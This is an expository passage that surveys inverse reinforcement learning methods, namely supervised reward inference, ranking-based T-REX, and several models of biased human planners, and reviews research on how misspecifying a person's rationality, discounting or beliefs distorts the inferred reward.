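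Pick-place needed far more data because it was difficult to predict a reward function accurate enough for another program to maximise. The goal itself was not hard to find. In a variant of the method, the network predicted the goal's coordinates and Meta-World's built-in controller used them to perform the task. This variant scored 0.76 with only 80 tasks, while SRI scored at most 0.50. It avoids the difficulty of predicting a reward function, but someone has to know in advance that three coordinates are enough to describe the goal.

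### Where labelled states are missing

Most of SRI's failures came from gaps in the labelled states. The network's predictions are unreliable in regions without labels, and some will be too high by chance. A policy trained to maximise predicted reward tends to find the regions where predictions are too high and stay there.

In ordinary imitation, the researcher can guard against this by penalising a policy for straying from the demonstrations. SRI cannot use that safeguard when the demonstrations are bad. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the policy near labelled states instead, or repeatedly labelling the states the policy visits. Either might work, but the second requires someone to keep supplying true rewards after training begins.

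Pick-place had another problem even where labels existed. Its reward jumps when the object reaches the goal, while the rewards for approaching and grasping the object are much smaller. The network reduced its squared error most by getting the jump right, and the resulting policies often failed to pick up the object. Gradually raising the share of pick-place states in the training data from 5 to 20 per cent pushed the network to learn the smaller rewards. The theorem is of little help here because it assumes that rewards change continuously from state to state.

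### The 2019 benchmark again

Schwarzer and colleagues also reran Shah and colleagues' gridworld benchmark, reusing the original code for the value iteration network where they could. They ran 30 trials, up from ten in 2019. In each trial, SRI and Algorithm 1 received 7,000 policies with known rewards, 5,000 for training and 2,000 for validation, and another 1,000 with unknown rewards to infer. In 2019, Algorithm 1 had trained on all 7,000. The methods that assume an optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrator received 8,000 policies with unknown rewards.

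The benchmark supplies complete policies instead of recordings, so this version of SRI used a U-Net, a network designed to turn one image into another. For each square, it took as input the probability of each of the five actions, the square's coordinates and whether there was a wall. It then output a reward for every square.

SRI had the best average score and matched or beat Algorithm 1 for all twelve demonstrators. Schwarzer and colleagues describe its results as close to the ceiling in every case, but show them in a bar chart without exact figures. The score is again percent reward, so the result mainly shows that SRI finds the best square.

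The rerun suggests that the known rewards contained plenty of useful information that Algorithm 1 failed to extract. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute this to a bottleneck in Algorithm 1, which must first approximate the demonstrator with a value iteration network and then search backwards through that approximation for the reward. An error in the approximation can lead the search to the wrong reward, whereas SRI trains directly on the rewards it has to predict.

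The 2019 results support this explanation because the search recovered nearly all of the reward when it used an exact planner that matched the demonstrator.

But SRI has another advantage that the rerun doesn't isolate. It trains on thousands of reward maps, each with exactly seven non-zero squares, and can learn that rewards are rare. Algorithm 1 uses the same maps only to train its planner, and its search can then put any reward on any square. Adding a preference for sparse rewards to that search would show how much of SRI's lead comes from learning that rewards are rare.

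### What a planner could still offer

SRI's success depends on thousands of labelled tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that 5,000 policies may be enough for a general-purpose network to beat one with built-in assumptions about planning. With only 50 policies, a planner might do better, because its structure rules out many explanations before training starts. The rerun did not vary the number of policies, so this possibility is untested. The value iteration network may not be the right planner for such a test, since Lee and colleagues found that its structure gave no advantage on smaller sets of mazes.

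A planner could also help when the demonstrator moves to a place with different transition probabilities, but only if it takes those probabilities as an input. In the hazard example, suppose ice raises the chance of slipping from 10 to 20 per cent. A detour by someone who plans accurately then implies a penalty above 2.5 instead of 5. SRI doesn't take the chance of slipping as an input, so it would infer the same penalty from the detour as it would on ordinary ground. The value iteration network would make the same mistake because its transition weights are fixed.

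It matters less if only the machine faces new conditions. Once SRI has inferred the reward, the machine can plan for its own surroundings, just as it could with a reward from Algorithm 1. Schwarzer and colleagues contrast this with another variant of their method, which predicts the best action in each state. That variant scored 0.79 on the gesture test, close to SRI's score, but its actions would be wrong if the robot's arm responded differently.

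Unfamiliar rewards are a harder case for SRI. A network trained on grids with seven rewards won't necessarily interpret a grid with fifty correctly. A good planner would predict how the person behaves under any reward function, including ones absent from training.

### Rankings as a cheaper label

People who cannot put a number on a reward can often say which of two attempts went better. Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX) learns from such judgements. As the notes *T-REX and D-REX* explain, it looks for a reward function under which every higher-ranked attempt has a larger total:

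Σ r(s) over attempt i < Σ r(s) over attempt j, whenever j ranks above i

Negating the reward reverses all these inequalities, so rankings rule out the inverted reward even if we don't assume the demonstrator is competent. They don't determine the reward's scale, because doubling every reward leaves the order unchanged.

A reward learned from rankings can also lead a machine to do better than the best attempt it was shown. Suppose three walks of equal length end five, three and one squares short of a goal, and a judge ranks closer finishes higher. A reward that keeps rising up to the goal fits this ranking, and a machine that maximised it would reach the goal, which none of the walkers did. A reward that peaks one square short also fits, so whether the machine improves on the best walk depends on which kind of reward function the network tends to learn.

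The judge must know what the person wanted but not how to achieve it. A poor chess player can still tell who won. Schwarzer and colleagues mention later methods that need no judge because they add random noise to the demonstrations and rank the noisier versions lower. Those methods again assume that the demonstrator does better than chance.

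## What a wrong fixed model of the human costs

Learning a planner takes thousands of demonstrations, and labeling them with true rewards takes more work. A researcher could instead use a simple fixed model of the person, such as Boltzmann rationality, and accept that it is slightly wrong. In Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, using a fixed model that ignored a systematic bias usually did little harm, as long as the model was right about the noise. Other experiments and several theorems suggest much greater harm.

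### Which planners a fixed model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two planners for the same world. The person uses planner g, and the observer assumes planner f. The observer sees the person's complete policy, g(R*), where R* is the true reward function, and looks for a reward function R_H that would produce the same policy under the assumed planner:

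f(R_H) = g(R*)

The assumed planner is robust to the person's planner if every solution R_H is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a machine cannot achieve the best policy and must choose among the others.

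By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model works for any planner that gives every action some probability and gives the best actions the most. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, and the person takes the better one 60 per cent of the time instead of the 73 per cent the Boltzmann rule predicts. The observer infers a gap of 0.41 instead of 1, but still knows which action is better. This no longer holds once a worse action becomes the most likely one in some state, as it does for the person who walks to work by the slower route every day.

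Under the stronger standard, it tolerates only a wrong noise coefficient β. If the observer assumes β = 1 for someone whose β is 2, the inferred rewards double and the ranking stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a limit on how suboptimal such a person can look to the observer. The limit grows with the square of the relative error in β, so it quadruples when the error rises from 10 to 20 per cent.

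The optimality model tolerates no error by either standard, because it treats everything the person does as optimal. Maximum causal entropy assumes that people seek reward while keeping their choices as random as possible, and its tolerance for error falls between those of the other two models.

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. If someone drinks tea because the coffee has run out, an observer who thinks there was coffee may conclude that they prefer tea. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines this kind of error, which can be catastrophic.

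### Small errors in discounting and transitions

None of these three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward function, but their two standards could not measure near-correctness.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced the standards with a distance called STARC. It removes the differences between two reward functions that never affect how they rank policies, rescales each remainder to length 1, and halves the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in reverse. A constant reward is 0.5 away from any reward function that ranks some policies above others. Skalse and Abate proved that if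 the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

A simplified version of their example shows why. A person can go straight to a destination for a reward of 1, or go through an intermediate stop for a reward of 0. The person's discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. One reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives −890 for entering the stop and 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a factor of 0.89, the detour is worth −890 + 890 = 0, as it should be. But a machine that plans with the correct factor of 0.9 values the detour at −890 + 900 = 10, and takes it.

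The theorem covers the worst case, and this example needs two enormous rewards that almost cancel. If the observer knows that every reward lies between -10 and 10, the same construction changes the detour's value by at most 0.1, too little to affect the choice. Skalse and Abate note that some of their negative results may disappear when the observer can rule out enough reward functions. For example, a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one transition carries any reward.

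The same theorem holds for transition probabilities, and in this case the rewards can be small. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where someone who steps right moves straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose the person loses 1 for moving straight right and gains 2 for either diagonal, so that trying to step right earns 1 on average. An observer who thinks stepping right always moves the person straight right sees them keep doing it and infers that they like moving straight right, when they actually dislike it.

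Tiny errors in the observed policy can be just as misleading. With β = 1, a person who values the left door 0.01 more than the right one chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Ruling out small rewards does not solve this, because large rewards can also nearly cancel, as the 890 and the 1,000 do.

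### When even the right model is not enough

An observer may model the person's discounting correctly and still not learn enough about the reward to guide a machine. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* proves this for hyperbolic discounters, among others. Suppose the person in the previous example discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, and the observer knows it. A reward of −5 for entering the stop and 10 for leaving it one step later add up to −5 + 10/2 = 0 for this person, so the observer cannot distinguish them from no reward. For a machine that discounts by a constant 0.9 per step, the same detour is worth −5 + 9 = 4, so the machine takes it.

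This affects any method that, like Shah and colleagues', learns a hyperbolic planner and then passes the inferred reward to an exact planner with a constant discount factor. The damage was evidently small in their gridworlds, since Algorithm 1 did well on the hyperbolic demonstrators.

It may also be unclear what the machine should do once it knows the reward. The same paper gives the example of someone who can buy a gym membership at a cost of 1, then exercise at a cost of 16, and then enjoy a benefit of 30. With k = 1, the plan looks worthwhile at the start, with a value of −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After buying the membership, the person values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1 and would rather go home. A machine acting for this person has to decide which judgement to follow. The paper leaves for later work what happens when the observer assumes the wrong form of discounting.

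### Worse than no inference

Chan and colleagues measured the cost of a wrong model in simulations. They created biased people by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time:

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | An average that gives better actions more weight | Noisy choices |
| Transition probabilities | Raised to a power n, or tilted towards good or bad outcomes | Over- or underconfidence, optimism or pessimism |
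| Reward | Logarithm of its size, with losses multiplied by c | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Close to the larger of the two | Judging an experience by its best moment |
| Discounting | Lower γ, fewer passes or a hyperbolic form | Myopia or a changing preference over time |

The experiment used 20 randomly generated tasks, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer watched up to 30 steps and updated the probability of each reward function by Bayes' rule. The score was the log loss, −log P(true reward), so lower is better. Assigning equal probability to all 64 reward functions gives a log loss of 4.16.

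Observers who assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 did worse with biased people than if they had kept their initial probabilities. In one of the paper's gridworld examples, a myopic person heads for a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon.

A small version of that example has a near reward two steps away and a far one six steps away. The person can collect only one, looks five steps ahead, and doesn't discount. The near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4, but the observer thinks it equally likely that the values are reversed. The person goes to the near reward. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 gives this choice a probability of 5 per cent under the true reward function and 95 per cent under the false one. The observer's probability for the true reward function therefore falls from 50 to 5 per cent, and the log loss rises from 0.69 to 3.05. An observer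 who knows about the myopia stays at 50 per cent, because the person would have gone to the near reward in either case.

In many cases, observers with an inexact model of the person's bias still did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true of observers who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and of those who confused a short horizon with a low discount factor.

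### When a bias reveals more

Chan and colleagues' more surprising result is that a biased person can reveal more about the rewards than a rational one if the observer models the bias correctly. In a variant of the same two-reward example, the observer knows that the far reward is worth 4 and thinks the near one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. A rational person goes to the far reward in both cases, so the observer learns nothing about the near one. The myopic person goes to the near reward if it is worth 1, but stays where they are if it is worth 0, because they see nothing worth having within five steps. An observer who knows about the myopia can therefore tell what the near reward is worth.

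Behaviour tells us about a reward function only if other reward functions would have led to different behaviour, and under optimal planning, many reward functions often lead to the same policy. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks an optimal policy reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational policy identifies it exactly. In the random tasks, every type of bias except altered perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that made inference more accurate than it was with a rational person.

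The same pattern appeared in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the driver had one of four reward functions. Assigning equal probability to all four gives a log loss of 1.39. The similarity and return columns come from a second method, which produces a single estimate of the reward. A similarity of 1 means that the estimate points in the same direction as the true reward.

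| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity to true reward | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver with the longest horizon merged between the same two cars under all four reward functions. The two drivers with shorter horizons went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their priorities.

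The last row also shows that a score based on return can be high even when the inferred reward is a poor match. The inferred reward has a similarity of only 0.350, yet optimising it still gives a return of 0.856. Percent reward has the same weakness.

These gains depend on the observer having an accurate model of the bias, which nobody has for real people. They show how much a good model of the planner could help, but not that a network could learn one.

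### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a better model of the person always leads to a better estimate of the reward. Their observer picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed actions most likely. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the person's action probabilities to the model's, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred θ.

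Their first theorem shows that for any task with continuous actions and any dataset, there can be a person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. The person's true θ is close to 0, so low numbers earn more, but they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The dataset contains only their choice of 1, so the observer infers that θ is close to 1.

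The interval is so narrow that the person almost never picks a number in it, so the two planners are nearly identical. The dataset is therefore very atypical of the person, and Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem gives a limit on the error:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · KL divergence

Hong and colleagues' bound on the error in the inferred reward requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least c everywhere. The observer then has a single best estimate, and the fit gets steadily worse further away from it. Hong and colleagues require this of both the assumed planner and the person's, but with unlimited data only the assumed planner needs to meet the condition. This helps because a researcher can inspect the assumed planner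 but not the person's. The true reward fits the behaviour worse than the best estimate does by at most the KL divergence between the two planners, and the curvature means that a reward that fits almost as well as the best estimate must be close to it.

In the earlier model with two doors, suppose the true preference for the left door is r = 1 and the person's noise coefficient is 1.2, but the observer assumes it is 1. The observer then infers r = 1.2, a squared error of 0.04. The KL divergence is 0.0037, and c is 0.045 if preferences range from −3 to 3, so the theorem bounds the squared error at 0.16.

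The condition can fail in very simple tasks. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could therefore have a θ in either range, and a slight change in the model could move the estimate from one range to the other.

Hong and colleagues also calculate upper bounds on the KL divergence for particular biases, but these are loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 9.1. By comparison, the divergence between someone who picks the better of two doors 88 per cent of the time and a model that chooses at random is 0.33.

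The experiments are more encouraging than these limits. In three 8×4 gridworlds, a person could walk past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1, and 30 per cent of steps went astray. The observer had to infer the goal's value from 64 options between 1 and 4. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of the person, both when the person underestimated how often steps went astray and when they discounted future rewards too steeply. Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the observer inferred the landing pad's position from 10,000 observations of simulated pilots. Some pilots misjudged their thrusters and others had not finished learning to fly.

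They then collected flights from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these flights, then mixed its policy with a nearly optimal one in different proportions to produce models progressively closer to the human policy. The reward error fell as the models improved, and there was no sign of a small modelling error causing a large reward error.

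Each of these experiments had only one unknown number to infer, so two large rewards could not cancel each other out. The mixtures also approached the human policy along a straight line, while a learned planner may be wrong in many unrelated ways.

### A planner that is slightly wrong everywhere

These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the researchers measured different things:

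| Work | Measure of reward error | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate | Difference in the ranking of policies | Worst case over all reward functions |
| Chan and colleagues | Log loss on the true reward | Average over simulated people, up to 30 steps each |
| Hong and colleagues | Squared distance between parameters | Average over datasets, one reward that fits best |
| Shah and colleagues | Return from the inferred reward | Average over simulated people, complete policies |

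Skalse and Abate criticise how Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions. By that measure, doubling a reward function moves it far from the original even though no preference changes, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits best, which usually fails in practice. Without that assumption, rewards that cancel, such as the 890 and the 1,000, are possible again. Hong and colleagues' bound therefore applies when something else has already resolved the ambiguity between rewards. Skalse and Abate's theorems describe what can happen if the ambiguity remains.

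The measures also help explain why ignoring a bias did so little harm in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds and so much in Chan and colleagues' tasks. Shah and colleagues used percent reward, which mostly depends on finding the best square. Chan and colleagues used log loss, which heavily penalises confidence in a wrong reward function, even one that recommends the right actions.

Learning the planner does not remove these problems. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) credit Shah and colleagues with pioneering learned models of the person, but argue that any realistic model, learned or designed, will contain some error. A value iteration network is likely to get the discount factor and every transition probability slightly wrong, errors for which Skalse and Abate found no guarantee.

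Hong and colleagues' bound is somewhat encouraging for a learned planner, but its condition probably fails for a value iteration network. Each update in the network takes a maximum over actions, and in the three-by-three grid a similar maximum, over two possible rewards, makes both low and high values of θ fit. The bound also depends on how much the two planners differ under the true reward function. Algorithm 1 could estimate this difference on known-reward tasks held back from training, but Algorithm 2 cannot because it has no such tasks.

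Restricting the rewards may therefore help as much as improving the planner. Shah and colleagues' loss did not penalize large rewards that cancel each other out. Limiting the size of the rewards, or favoring reward functions with few non-zero squares, would rule out many of Skalse and Abate's counterexamples, as long as the true reward function also meets the restriction.

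## Planner models with a few free parameters

Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between assuming a planner and learning all of it from data. The researcher writes most of the planner by hand and leaves a few parameters to be learned, such as how noisy a person's choices are or how steeply they discount the future. These take much less data to learn than the weights of a value iteration network and are easier to interpret. But the researcher has to guess in advance what kinds of mistakes people make. The inverted reward may also become a possible solution again if some setting of the parameters makes the planner minimise reward.

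### One number for noise

The smallest model of this kind is the Boltzmann rule with its coefficient β as the only free parameter. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fit β separately to each type of feedback that a person gives a robot: demonstrating a task, saying which of two paths is better, or choosing the point at which the robot should stop. Someone steering with a clumsy controller makes more mistakes than someone comparing two finished paths, so one β is unlikely to suit both.

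To estimate β, the researchers tell the person which reward to pursue, then find the β that makes the person's choices most likely. In the earlier two-door model, β would be 1 for a person who chose the better door 88 per cent of the time and 0.2 for one who chose it 60 per cent of the time.

Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the left-hand door is worth 1 more than the right-hand door, but the observer thinks it equally likely to be worth 1 less. The person opens the right-hand door by mistake. If the observer assumes β = 0.2, their probability for the true reward falls from 50 to 45 per cent. If they assume β = 5, it falls to 0.7 per cent. When the person never makes mistakes, the true reward fits at least as well as any other whatever β the observer assumes, so a low value only makes the observer slower to reach a conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues therefore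 advise choosing a low β when there is no good estimate.

They also tested whether fitting β helps with systematic biases. Their simulated people moved around a 10×10 grid of squares whose colours determined the reward. They measured regret, which is 0 if a robot using the inferred reward does as well as possible and 1 if it does no better than acting at random. For people who were myopic and also gave too much weight to the best moment of an experience, regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1 and 0.11 with a fitted β. An exact model of both biases reduced it to 0.05. Fitting β, which treats the biases as extra noise, therefore gave most of the benefit of modelling them exactly, although the margins of error were around 0.1.

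Fitting β did not help with optimism, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best value of β varied from one reward function to another, so a value learned on the known rewards did not carry over to others. The Boltzmann rule fit extremely optimistic behaviour badly under every reward function. It fit extremely myopic behaviour equally well under nearly every reward function, so the observer could not tell which was true.

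Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the grid at six steps per second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the person did not press a key in time. The comparisons had no time limit. The researchers fit β on four reward functions and inferred the fifth, then repeated this with each of the others left out, which gave 35 trials.

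| Feedback | Result of fitting β instead of assuming β = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Robot chooses which to request | Much better | 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so there was little to gain from modelling their errors. The largest gain came when the robot could choose the type of feedback, because a robot that models demonstrations as noisy can ask for comparisons instead. Five trials from one person are not independent, so the p-values may overstate the evidence from such a small group.

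Ghosal and colleagues do not allow β to be negative, so better actions are always at least as likely as worse ones. This excludes the inverted reward. If a person reliably chose the worse door in the tasks with known rewards, the best-fitting value allowed would be zero, and the observer would learn nothing from that person's later choices, which is a fairly safe failure. Allowing a negative β would be useful with known rewards, but without them it would bring back the inverted solution.

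*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces β with a function β(s), so that a person can be careful in some states and careless in others. This still doesn't account for someone who takes the slower route to work every day, because even if β is zero at the fork, the model predicts that they take each route half the time.

### Named biases

A researcher who has particular biases in mind can infer which of them a person has. Evans and colleagues describe a person by a utility function, beliefs about the state of the world, a discounting constant k, a noise coefficient and a type. The type specifies whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated. All five start with uniform priors over a limited range. A program then computes how well each combination of values predicts the observed behaviour and updates that combination's probability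 by Bayes' rule.

The result is a set of explanations, each with a probability. Suppose a diner heads for a vegetarian cafe but turns into a donut shop on the way. Under the model, the diner is either very noisy or naive. A naive diner must prefer the cafe, since they set off for it, but not strongly enough to resist the donuts. Another diner takes a long detour to the cafe, past a closed noodle shop. That diner may have been avoiding the donuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

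Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements of the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the diner knew the area and had previously gone to the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, and the three most common kinds matched the model's top three for both walks. In the earlier example of three meals, two of them at a donut shop, 54 per cent of 50 people thought the diner preferred the cafe, and the model assigned that preference a probability of 59 per cent. With so few people, 54 per cent is too close to half to show that most people would infer a preference for the cafe.

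The people in these experiments judged a fictional diner, so there was no true preference to check their answers against. Their agreement with the model suggests that it contains some of the assumptions people make about one another, and according to Armstrong and Mindermann, an observer needs assumptions of this kind. But the experiments do not show that the model would recover a real person's preferences.

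Every type of agent in the model pursues what it wants, and the noise coefficient cannot be negative, so no setting describes a person who deliberately minimises reward. False beliefs can still lead someone to the opposite of what they want, but Evans and colleagues allow only a few, such as whether a shop is open. If the person has a bias that the model leaves out, the fitted model can only account for its effects as noise, a false belief or a preference. A high noise estimate would at least be a sign that something is missing.

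### False beliefs about actions

People can also be wrong about what their actions do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) infers a person's beliefs about transition probabilities when the reward function is known. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) infers the beliefs and the reward jointly with a method called GeReL, which uses ratings of a robot's behaviour.

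One example is a robot vacuum cleaner that skips the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for doing the right thing. A method that assumes the owner understands the robot will then learn the wrong reward.

GeReL assumes that the owner imagines the best policy for the robot, given the owner's reward function and beliefs. The predicted rating is the maximum rating times the geometric mean of the probabilities that this imagined policy gives to the robot's actions. For example, if the policy gives the robot's two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is √0.36 = 0.6, so the predicted rating is 3 out of 5. GeReL looks for rewards and beliefs that predict the ratings the owner gave.

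Gong and Zhang simulated a person who mistakenly thought that a robot's up and down commands were swapped. On a 7×7 grid, the distance between the learned and true rewards was 12.2 for GeReL, compared with 23.3 and 26.7 for two methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct. Those two methods learned roughly the opposite of the person's true preferences.

In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people rated a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a different mobile robot, but both groups rated the same seven runs. Twelve people in each group gave valid responses. Before the ratings, they answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

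| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill when it uses an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| How much do you care about it getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 |

The humanoid was in fact less likely to spill the coffee. From the ratings, GeReL correctly inferred that people expected more spills from the humanoid and cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. A version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared less. This is useful evidence because the researchers had asked people what they wanted, but it tests only the direction of a difference between two small groups.

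GeReL has far more than a few free parameters, because it learns a separate probability distribution for every state and action, or 196 distributions on the 7×7 grid. With this much freedom, a planner that always maximises reward can behave like one that minimises it. For example, someone who wants to reach the top of the grid but thinks the up and down commands are swapped will mostly press down, just like someone who wants to reach the bottom and understands the commands.

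Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply to GeReL, because the theorem lets the planning process vary and GeReL fixes it. They are right about the theorem, but the example of the swapped commands shows that fixing the process doesn't determine the sign of the reward. They accept that the solution is not unique and that learning the beliefs makes this worse. The method therefore relies on prior assumptions about which beliefs are plausible. It can also mistake other biases for false beliefs, for example by attributing the effects of a short planning horizon to a belief that distant places are hard to reach.

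### Limited time to think

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) model people who reason correctly but stop too early. Their planner is an algorithm that improves its answer step by step, and its free parameter is the number of steps it runs. They infer this number together with the person's goal.

In the earlier strip of five squares, a person who plans with only three passes of value iteration moves left from the second square, towards a small reward on the first. An observer who assumes unlimited planning concludes that this reward is worth at least 0.81, compared with 1 for the reward on the last square. An observer who knows about the three-pass limit can conclude only that the small reward is positive.

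Jacob and colleagues tested the model on three tasks: inferring people's destinations from their routes, inferring speakers' meanings from their words, and predicting moves in human chess games. It matched or beat Boltzmann models on all three. The inferred budgets also correlated with players' skill and the difficulty of the task, which suggests that they measure something real about the person. A budget can represent a chess beginner who consistently misses deep combinations, whom a Boltzmann coefficient would treat as a grandmaster who makes mistakes more often.

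A person who stops planning too early may choose badly, but the algorithm always searches for better actions, so changing the budget alone cannot produce the inverted reward. However, the budget cannot represent a bias unrelated to thinking time. An overconfident person underestimates the chance of slipping even after planning for a long time, and the model would have to attribute the resulting behaviour to the goal or to a misleading budget.

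### Habits instead of separate slips

Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution doesn't require the researcher to specify a bias. It assumes that the person follows a single randomly drawn policy, whereas the ordinary Boltzmann rule draws a new random error at every choice. Policies with higher returns have higher prior probability, and the observer updates these probabilities as the person acts.

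In a simplified version, the person who walks to work by route A (worth 1) when route B is worth 2 has a habit of taking one of the routes and keeps to it nine days out of ten. The habit of taking A is worth 1.1 per day on average and the habit of taking B is worth 1.9, so with β = 1 the habit of taking A has a prior probability of 31 per cent. After four days of route A, the observer is nearly certain of this habit and predicts A for the fifth day with a probability of 90 per cent. The ordinary Boltzmann model still gives A a probability of 27 per cent.

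The same idea could make reward inference less overconfident. An observer who initially thinks the true and swapped values equally likely would assign 69 per cent probability to the swapped values after four days of route A, while the ordinary Boltzmann observer assigns them 98 per cent. The first observer would still assign them 69 per cent after ten days, because it counts the habit as one mistake instead of ten. It still favours the wrong values, but other evidence could easily change its conclusion.

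Laidlaw and Dragan use the distribution to predict behaviour and to help an AI system work with people, not to infer rewards. They report that it did as well as models trained to imitate people while using far less data. It adapts to a person during a single episode.

A positive β makes high-return policies more likely, so the model favours the true reward over its inverse when the person does well. It gives a low but nonzero prior probability to a person who does badly, so the family includes nearly any bias. The drawback is that the model describes habits without explaining them. Knowing that someone takes route A each morning does not show whether they would make a similar mistake in another town, whereas a model of overconfidence or myopia might.

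### What a driver notices

In October 2025, Banerjee and colleagues published a more detailed model of one bias, inattention. In their model, a driver plans well but considers only the objects they have noticed. The observer knows the reward function and tries to infer which kinds of object the driver tends to notice or ignore, a problem the researchers call attention-aware inverse planning.

At the start of a trip, the driver chooses a set of objects C to keep in mind, which cognitive scientists call a construal. The driver then follows the policy that would be optimal if nothing else were on the road. The probability of choosing C is

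P(C) ∝ exp( V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ · nᵢ(C) )

V(C) is the return the driver would really get by planning with those objects alone. The second term subtracts one point for each object, because paying attention takes effort. In the last term, nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in the set, and λᵢ is the driver's bias towards noticing them. The λ values are the only unknowns, and a negative λᵢ means the driver tends to ignore objects of type i.

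The researchers first used a small grid called DrivingWorld. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone, and −100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. On ice, the car slips sideways with probability 0.4.

Suppose one patch of ice lies between two cones and another between two parked cars, and the driver can avoid either without losing any reward. Overlooking the first patch lowers the expected reward by 0.4 × 10 = 4. Overlooking the second lowers it by 0.4 × 200 = 80, because a driver who crashes there also loses the reward at the goal. The table shows the resulting probability that a driver notices each patch.

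| Bias towards ice (λ) | Ice between cones | Ice between parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| −10 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| −100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

A moderate bias therefore affects behaviour only where little is at stake. Banerjee and colleagues show the same pattern in one scene. A driver with λ = −10 crosses one patch and avoids the other, while a driver with λ = −100 crosses both.

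To infer λ, the observer has to consider everything the driver might have noticed:

P(path | λ) = Σ P(C | λ) · P(path | C)

The sum runs over all the sets of objects C. The observer picks the λ values that make the recorded paths most likely.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 towards ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 trips across 25 scenes. The method recovered the biases towards ice and cones well, but not the bias towards parked cars, because that bias rarely affects what the driver does. Driving into a parked car carries a total penalty of 200, so even a driver with λ = −50 nearly always notices one in the way and behaves much like a driver with no bias.

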